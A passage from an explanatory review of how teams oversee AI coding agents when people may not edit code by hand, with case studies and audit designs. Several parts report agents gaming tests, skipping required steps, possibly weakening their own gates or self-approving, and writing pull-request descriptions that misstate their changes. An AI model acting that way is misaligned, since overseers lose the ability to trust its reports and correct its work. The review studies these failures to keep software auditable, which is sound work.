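The researchers were judging their own project, and an AI assistant drafted the paper under Weber's direction before they edited it. They have since built a second program, a document review tool, with the gates in place from the start. They didn't see the earlier failures again, but Weber was the developer both times and had learned from the first project. The grading tool is now in a university pilot that runs until March 2027.

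### A healthcare platform whose checks failed silently

In Ferris and Bonilla's study, the person responsible for the software had no formal training in software engineering. She used agents to build the platform, which handles scheduling, payroll and notes for a healthcare practice. She couldn't have corrected it by hand, so a ban on hand edits would have made little difference to her.

The operator kept control of the main decisions instead. She approved or revised the agent's plan before the agent wrote any code. A second agent, which hadn't been given the first one's conversation, reviewed the code. She then tried the result on a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. Agents had no access to the practice's real data. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, without showing any model the others' answers.

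The agent fixed each confirmed failure, looked for similar faults elsewhere and, where appropriate, added a test. The operator didn't trust a test just because it passed, so she had the original fault put back to see whether the test would detect it.

Ferris and Bonilla compared the resulting checks with four outside sources, including lists of common security weaknesses and US rules for protecting health data. Nobody had consulted these sources when creating the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 relevant items. This is a good result for someone who couldn't read the code expertly, but it shows only that a check existed for each of those 69 items, not that the platform was secure. The agents may also have learned the published lists during training.

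Some of the checks that were supposed to supervise the platform also failed:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure.
- One report left out any check that returned no result. If 17 of 20 checks had passed, one had failed and two had returned nothing, it would have shown 17 out of 18, or 94%, instead of 85%.
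- One monitor mistook a long but legitimate job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

The operator could judge a scheduling page by using it, but she couldn't check backups or audits that way, so she relied on other software to check that they were working. Adding another reviewing agent helped in some ways, but she then also had to know what it had examined and what its approval meant. The agents that built and reviewed the platform came from the same model family, so they may have shared some blind spots.

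Ferris and Bonilla relied on two interviews with the operator and six months of project records. They note that she had helped create the process she described, which may have made the account too favorable. They can't show whether a trained programmer would have avoided the failures. Their last interview was in August 2026, and there is no known report on the platform since then.

### Comparing the accounts

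| Account | Does a person have to read the code before it merges? | What does a person decide? | What went wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopopolo | No | Whether to release the product | An engineer lost track of the code |
| Stack | No | What to build, and disputes over plans | Faults passed all five merge gates |
| McCarthy | No, the team forbids it | What the scenarios should test | Agents wrote code to trick the tests |
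| exe.dev | Yes, except for botd | Whether to merge each change | The unread tool collapsed |
| Weber and colleagues | No | Whether each change works on real data | The assistant skipped a step, and exams' data got mixed up |
| Ferris and Bonilla | No | Whether to accept each plan and release | Monitors and audits failed silently |

The companies' figures count pull requests, releases and closed issues. A team could double all of these by splitting its work into smaller pieces, or by introducing faults and then fixing them. None of the companies reports how many faults reached users or how long they went unnoticed, and none compares its results with those of a similar team that allows hand edits.

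Estimates of time saved are also unreliable. Weber and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show that current agents slow people down. The same paper cites a study of a company that told its developers to double their output. They did, but the load on reviewers also doubled, and automated review overtook human review. Pressure for output can therefore reduce the share of code that people review, even when developers are allowed to write code by hand.

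The accounts probably make the ban look more successful than it is. OpenAI sells the agent its team used, exe.dev provides machines for running agents, and the new owner of StrongDM sells products for controlling them. Teams that tried the ban and gave up have less reason to write about it. Lopopolo, Stack and Weber also started with empty codebases, where agents could follow one set of patterns from the beginning. Their experience may not apply to a team that inherits a 20-year-old codebase.

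The hard part of the failures that the researchers documented was noticing them. Once Weber saw that exams had been mixed up, she could get them corrected without typing any code. The healthcare operator wouldn't have learned that her audit had stopped by having permission to edit files. Someone who had written the exam software by hand might have remembered that the question identifiers weren't unique, but neither Weber's several hundred tests nor the assistant that wrote all the code had revealed this.

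## Workflow designs that keep people able to audit

The people in these accounts could usually get a fault corrected once they noticed it, so a workflow has to help them notice faults and understand enough to judge a correction. To audit the software, they also need evidence of what it does, why it does it and who approved it, and that evidence can't depend on what the agent tells them.

Each design in the table is meant to protect people's power to read, write or veto changes, or the understanding that all three require. No known study has tested any of them on a team that bans hand edits.

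| Design | What it protects | Tested with people? | Does it fit a ban on hand edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps of a change | Reading | Yes | Yes |
| Editable summaries | Writing | Yes | Yes |
| Specifications as the only thing people edit | Writing | Only one developer's trial | Yes, it includes a ban |
| Files reserved for people | Writing | No, only proposed | Only with an exception |
| Emergency route for hand edits | Writing | No, only proposed | Only with an exception |
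| Gates the agent can't alter | Veto | No, but one project uses something close | Yes |
| Oversight that tightens with risk | Veto | No, only simulated or proposed | Yes |
| Explanations before merging | Understanding | Yes, with novices | Yes |
| Regular maintenance by hand | Understanding | No, only proposed | Only with an exception |

### Reading: maps of a change

A diff shows which lines changed but not how the affected parts of the program fit together. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that draws the codebase as boxes joined by arrows. After an agent changes the code, the tool highlights the boxes and arrows for whatever the agent added, modified or removed. A developer can zoom in from the whole system to a single component. If the shop had asked for a tax correction and the map highlighted the login system, the reviewer would know to look there.

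Twelve people, nine of them students, used Rasoi on their own projects for a week. One had asked an agent to make an app "more robust" and saw from the map that the agent had also removed a warning sound. Another had asked an agent to split a codebase into modules, saw no new parts on the map, and found that the code was broken when they ran it.

Ten of the 12 participants said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding, but only two said it increased their trust in the agent. That is encouraging, because an auditor needs to understand the software whether or not the agent is trustworthy. The study had no comparison group, though, and didn't test whether the participants' understanding was correct.

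The main weakness is that Rasoi draws the map from the coding agent's own description, which could be wrong if the agent has misunderstood its change. A map of components also can't show a fault inside one of them. The till's map would look the same whether the program rounded the tax per item or on the total.

Chou and colleagues tested a similar map, drawn by a separate model, in a randomized experiment with 16 developers. Everyone used the same agent to make three successive changes to a program that converts text into web pages. Half had the map as well as the chat window. The developers then answered questions about the features they had asked for, and could look at the project while answering.

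The median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it, so the map made no clear difference to overall comprehension. But the groups seemed to know different things. Each earned 44 points on these questions, but map users earned 37 of them for explaining how components were related, compared with 27 for the others, who did better at giving exact locations in the code. An auditor can search for a location, so knowing the relationships is probably more useful.

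Map users also kept a steady pace, while the others took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first. Chou and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and a language model marked the comprehension answers, so both results need repeating.

All eight map users admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. The tests had passed, and the map didn't require anyone to look further.

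### Writing: giving people something else to edit

#### Editable summaries

Tang, Meininger and colleagues (2026), in *NaturalEdit*, describe an editor extension that lets people change code by changing an English summary of it. The extension links each phrase of the summary to the matching lines of code. A correction takes three steps:

1. The developer types an instruction, and the tool proposes a new summary with the altered words marked.
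2. The developer edits or approves the new summary.
3. A language model changes the code to match, and the tool shows a diff of the code along with an updated summary.

For the till, the proposed summary might replace "rounds the tax on each item" with "rounds the tax once, on the basket total". The programmer could then catch a misunderstanding before the model wrote any code.

Twenty developers tried NaturalEdit and a simpler version that had a fixed summary, didn't link it to the code and didn't help them rewrite it. They got 95.0% of the work right with NaturalEdit and 81.7% with the simpler version, in about the same time. They also said they understood the code better with NaturalEdit, but the researchers didn't test their understanding or compare NaturalEdit with an ordinary coding agent or with typing the changes by hand.

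In a separate test without human participants, going through a summary instead of giving the model a direct instruction lowered the success rate by about two percentage points on average. Most errors arose because the summary left out or simplified an important detail, such as a boundary condition. The till's rounding rule is such a detail. The summary "Adds 20% tax, rounded to the nearest penny" describes the till both before and after the correction, so an auditor who read only that summary would miss the difference.

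NaturalEdit still lets people edit the code by hand. After a hand edit, the tool treats the code as correct and checks whether the summary's links still hold. The sync regions described earlier copied a person's exact text back into the model, whereas NaturalEdit relies on a language model to describe the edit in new words, which it may do badly.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers came closer to a ban on manual edits. In *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification*, Tang, Smith and colleagues (2025) encouraged 15 developers to make changes through a model instead of by hand. For each part of a task, the developers could write an instruction, edit a summary or do both.

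| Method the developers chose | Share of subtasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 42.2% | 84.2% |
| Summaries only | 31.9% | 93.0% |
| Both | 25.9% | 80.0% |

The developers chose which method to use, so these rates don't show that summaries work better. They tended to use summaries for small edits, and some may have used both methods only because the first had failed. Several said that editing a summary forced them to understand the code. But they preferred direct instructions when in a hurry, so a team that made summaries optional might lose this benefit on its most rushed corrections.

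#### Specifications as the only thing people edit

A team can also make a written specification the permanent source of the program. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, calls this "spec-as-source" when people edit the specification and never the code. Böckeler tried a framework, then in private beta, that Tessl was using to explore this approach. It generated one code file from each specification and put the comment "GENERATED FROM SPEC - DO NOT EDIT" at the top, though the comment alone doesn't prevent anyone from editing the code.

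Ideally, an auditor would have to read only the specification. But when Böckeler generated code several times from the same specification, the results differed. Adding detail to the specification could make the results more repeatable, but it also gave people more to read. Even then, an auditor would need to check that the code did what the specification required.

Other specification tools also gave people more to read. Amazon's Kiro turned a small bug into four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria. GitHub's spec-kit produced so many repetitive documents that Böckeler would "rather review code than all these markdown files". The agent using spec-kit also mistook notes about existing code for a request to write it again, and created duplicates.

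Böckeler had worked on model-driven projects and wondered whether spec-as-source would combine their inflexibility with the unpredictability of language models. The trials were one developer's, using early versions in September 2025. The tools may have improved since then, but writing a complete specification is difficult with any tool.

#### Files reserved for people

A team could reserve a few files for people to edit by hand and stop the agent from changing them. Nobody is known to have tested whether this helps people understand or audit the rest of the code.

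The most useful file to reserve in the shop might be a list of correct results, which doesn't require programming skill to maintain. The accountant could work these out on paper and type them in:

```text
prices               expected tax
0.99                 0.20
0.99, 0.99, 0.99     0.59
```

The agent could read the list and test the till against it, but it couldn't change 0.59 to 0.60 to make faulty code pass. The list would catch only faults that affect the baskets on it, so somebody would have to keep adding baskets that might expose others.

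Hedwig, the agent that learns how often to consult its user, has the closest known mechanism. A developer can write a rule such as "never write to files under config/prod/", and the program that runs the model blocks any edit that would break it.

#### An emergency route for hand edits

A team that normally bans hand edits could allow them when the agent is unavailable, under suspicion or repeatedly failing. This too is only a proposal. A second person would give a named programmer temporary write access to the code. The programmer would type the correction, record the reason and put the change through the usual gates.

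The team would then have to tell the agent why the edit was made, so that the agent doesn't undo it. Hedwig's mechanism could help, since it stores developers' corrections as short notes and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. The programmer should also add a test.

The route would be useless if nobody still knew the code well enough to use it. A team could test this by having people fix a planted fault in a copy of the product without the agent. It should also count how often people use the real route. If they need it every week, the agent or its harness is failing at something, and the ban may be obscuring how much work still requires a person.

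### Veto: gates and check-ins

#### Gates the agent can't alter

A veto is of little use if the agent can remove it. zmNinjaNg's *Agent development model* describes how one maintainer runs an app for viewing security cameras. Agents write most of the code, and nobody reviews the diffs line by line. For new features, the maintainer approves a short design before the agents start work. Every change must pass automated tests and other checks before merging, and the maintainer tries out some features on real devices.

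An audit of the project found that every rule had been broken except those with an automatic check. Weber's experience with the skipped checkpoint was similar. The maintainer merged 2,313 commits in eight months and reverted only 14, but that count leaves out faults that nobody noticed or that somebody repaired with a new commit.

A gate can catch only the problems it checks for. One of the project's rules requires the app to get its refresh intervals from the user's settings. The gate confirms that the functions named in the rule still exist, but it can't detect new code that bypasses them and refreshes every 30 seconds. In another case, a tool that shortened output to save money hid a failing test and made a failed gate look successful. The maintainer discovered this only by rerunning the original commands.

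The gates are also in the same repository as the code, so an agent could propose a change that weakens one. The maintainer has to approve changes to the rules, but might not notice an altered test among hundreds of other lines. A team could keep its most important gates in a repository that the agent's account can't write to. On GitHub, it could instead require a named "code owner" to approve any change to those files or to the list of owners.

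Developers seem to want this separation. Those surveyed for *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) wanted AI systems that write tests to be unable to certify their own work, and said AI reviewers shouldn't approve pull requests.

#### Check-ins that depend on risk

People who have to approve everything may stop reading what they approve. Hedwig is designed to save their attention for risky actions. It scores each action using 13 features, such as the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect, and whether the developer approved similar changes before. In one demonstration, the agent went ahead without comment if the score was above 0.90 and had to stop and ask if it was below 0.20. For scores in between, it went ahead but flagged the action for later inspection.

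Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 edits with simulated developers. Another model judged that a cautious developer would want to approve four of the edits beforehand. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code asked about only two of the four, although its instruction file included instructions to ask about the other two. With a more trusting simulated developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig still checked in four times and Claude Code never did. These results come from a single run, and Hedwig had a history of decisions to learn from, while Claude Code had only written instructions.

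Hedwig's learning could also weaken oversight. Approvals make it ask less often, so a developer who approves changes without reading them may teach it to stop asking. It accounts for how carefully people review, which may limit the problem. The score also includes the model's confidence in its own work. In tests with three simulated developers, including a cautious one, Hedwig learned to give that confidence more weight in favor of going ahead. A model that is confidently wrong could therefore get less supervision. Developers can withdraw Hedwig's freedom in one area, such as tax, without erasing the rest of what it has learned.

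Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes fixed levels of oversight for banks and other regulated businesses:

| What the change affects | What a person has to do | Kang's example |
|---|---|---|
| A function for which the regulator requires human oversight | Approve the approach before the agent writes code, then approve the release | The threshold for approving a loan |
| Customers directly, or indirectly if it involves personal data or can't be undone | Approve the release | A transfer screen in a banking app |
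| Low-risk internal work | Respond if monitoring finds a problem | An extra field in an internal log |

One workflow would never let an agent approve a change it wrote. The system would store the test results, the reviewer's identity and a signed approval in records that people could add to but not alter. These records would help an auditor, although they can't show how carefully the reviewer examined the change.

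Kang intends uncertain cases to go to the strictest level, but the published procedure doesn't always send them there, because it checks whether a change affects customers directly before it checks how certain the classification is. If the shop changed its till and nobody was sure whether the regulator required human oversight of the calculation, the change would get only the middle level. A person would have to approve the release, but not the rounding rule beforehand.

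The lowest level relies on monitoring, which failed silently on the healthcare platform. Kang estimates from assumed figures that the whole scheme would preserve 84–97% of the speed of unsupervised agents, but nobody has tried it in practice.

#### What Article 14 requires

Kang matches the strictest level to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to reject or stop the system. They must also be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

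Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems, so it doesn't cover code repositories in general or an ordinary till. A tool like Weber's, which proposes exam grades, would probably count as high-risk if a university used it in the EU. Even then, the article would cover teachers' oversight of the grading, but it has no rule on whether a person or an agent should type corrections to the code.

### Understanding: explanations and practice

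A team can require people to show they understand a change before it is added to the software. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a gate called VibeCheck that blocks AI-written code until the user explains how it works. An automated judge rejects explanations that only describe what appears on the screen. For the till, it should reject "this fixes the tax" but accept "this adds the prices before rounding, so the rounding differences no longer build up."

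The experiment randomly assigned 78 novices to work without AI, with unrestricted AI or with the gate. Because it included only novices, it can't show whether such a gate would help experienced reviewers. People could also paste in an explanation from another AI, and the judge could accept a plausible but wrong one.

Asking reviewers a question with a definite answer would avoid relying on the judge. Before a reviewer merges the tax correction, the workflow could require them to predict the tax on three items at 0.99 and on one item, then run the program and compare. This suggestion is untested. It would make reviewers think about what the code does, though a reviewer who already knew the right answers could give them without reading the code.

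Regular maintenance by hand would also help people keep their understanding of the code, by giving them the kind of practice Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. For example, a different programmer each week could make one small repair without the agent. If editing by hand were strictly banned, the team would have to make these repairs on a copy of the code. No known study has tested such a schedule.

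People already seem to get plenty of this practice without a ban. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that people made about 83% of the later changes to files that agents had created. Most of these changes extended features instead of fixing bugs. Some of the changes credited to people may have involved unrecorded AI help.

The same study found that agent-written files changed less often than files written by people. The code may have needed less work, or developers may have avoided it because they found it hard to understand. A team that schedules maintenance by hand should include files that nobody has opened for a long time, since people are unlikely to choose those themselves.

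### Auditing the tax correction

Suppose an auditor examines the till six months after the rounding correction. The programmer had told the agent to round once, on the basket total. The agent changed the calculation, added a test and recorded the rule, and somebody approved the pull request. The auditor wants to know whether the tax is right and whether a person decided to calculate it this way.

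The 239 software practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they gave more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations before approving an AI-written change. They also valued clear statements of who owned the change and where the code came from. An auditor needs the same things but has to reconstruct them from records.

#### The charged amount

The auditor begins with a receipt for three items at 0.99 each, which shows 0.59 in tax and a total of 3.56. The till that printed the receipt runs the agent's code, so the auditor calculates the tax by hand, then checks the total against the card company's record of the payment. The old calculation would have given a total of 3.57.

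To check that the till doesn't always round down, the auditor also finds a sale of a single item at 0.99. The total should be 1.19, but rounding down would give 1.18.

#### The code

Next, the auditor has to find the code that was running when the customer paid, because the repository may contain a newer version than the till. The release record should identify the version, and the auditor can check this by comparing checksums of the installed files with those of that version in the repository. This comparison is especially important if the agent wrote the release record.

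The relevant line is:

```python
tax = round(sum(prices) * 0.20, 2)
```

The agent wrote this line and any comment or summary that explains it. The auditor can ignore the explanations, copy the program to a separate machine and enter the two baskets. Reading the line is still useful because it may suggest cases that nobody has tried. For example, a 20% tax on a total in whole pennies never ends in exactly half a penny, but a 5% tax can, since the tax on 0.10 is 0.005. If the shop starts selling goods taxed at 5%, it will need to decide how to round halves.

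#### The diff

An agent's code usually lacks the labels that some aviation generators add, so the auditor relies on the history that Git keeps. If the calculation is on line 12 of `till.py`, this command lists the commits that changed it:

```text
git log -L 12,12:till.py
```

Git computes the diff from the saved files, so it shows what changed even if the agent wrote an inaccurate commit message or pull request description. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches between description and code in 1.7% of the agent-written pull requests it studied. Some descriptions claimed changes the agent hadn't made, and others understated how much it had changed.

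The auditor should therefore read the complete diff before the description. The diff should contain the calculation, the test and the recorded rule. Any other change, such as one to how the till stores prices, would need its own explanation. The auditor also has to check that nobody could have rewritten the history. GitHub can block rewrites on a protected branch, but an administrator may be able to turn the protection off.

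#### The instruction

The diff shows that the rounding changed but not why. The agent may write in the pull request that "the user asked for tax to be rounded on the total", but that is a paraphrase. The auditor needs the programmer's original message, from an issue posted under the programmer's own account or from a session log that the agent couldn't edit. If the team kept neither, the auditor can't tell whether the programmer or the agent chose the rule.

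The programmer's message may not give a reason either. Here the shop made the decision, so the auditor asks the accountant for a record of it and compares that record with the rule in the agent's instruction file. Developers surveyed for *What Should I Do?* (2026) wanted similar links when AI helped them design software, so that people could trace design decisions and check the sources behind them.

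#### The test

The agent wrote the test for the three-item basket and may also have reported that it passed. The auditor has to check where the expected result came from. If the agent ran its new code and copied the answer into the test, the test would pass even if the answer was wrong. The accountant's calculation of 0.59 gives the auditor an independent figure to compare with the expected result.

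The auditor then runs the test on a separate copy, without going through the agent, and restores the old calculation to see whether the test fails. The operator of the healthcare platform checked her tests the same way. A version that always rounds down would still pass the three-item test, so the team also needs the test for a single item.

Finally, the auditor checks that the test is a gate and that the agent can't edit the expected result without a person's approval.

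#### The approver

A commit's author name is weak evidence, because Git lets whoever makes the commit enter any name. GitHub's review record is better, since it shows which account approved the pull request and when. The auditor has to confirm that the approval came after the final change. Unless the team has set GitHub to cancel old approvals when new code arrives, an approval stands even if the agent adds code afterward.

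The account that gave the approval may not identify a person, either. If the agent can use a programmer's account, it could give the approval itself. If the agent has its own account, the programmer who wrote the instruction may be able to approve the result without anyone else looking at it. The auditor can check the permissions that applied at the time and then talk to the approver. Someone who reviewed the change properly should be able to explain why three items at 0.99 carry 0.59 in tax, and how they checked it.
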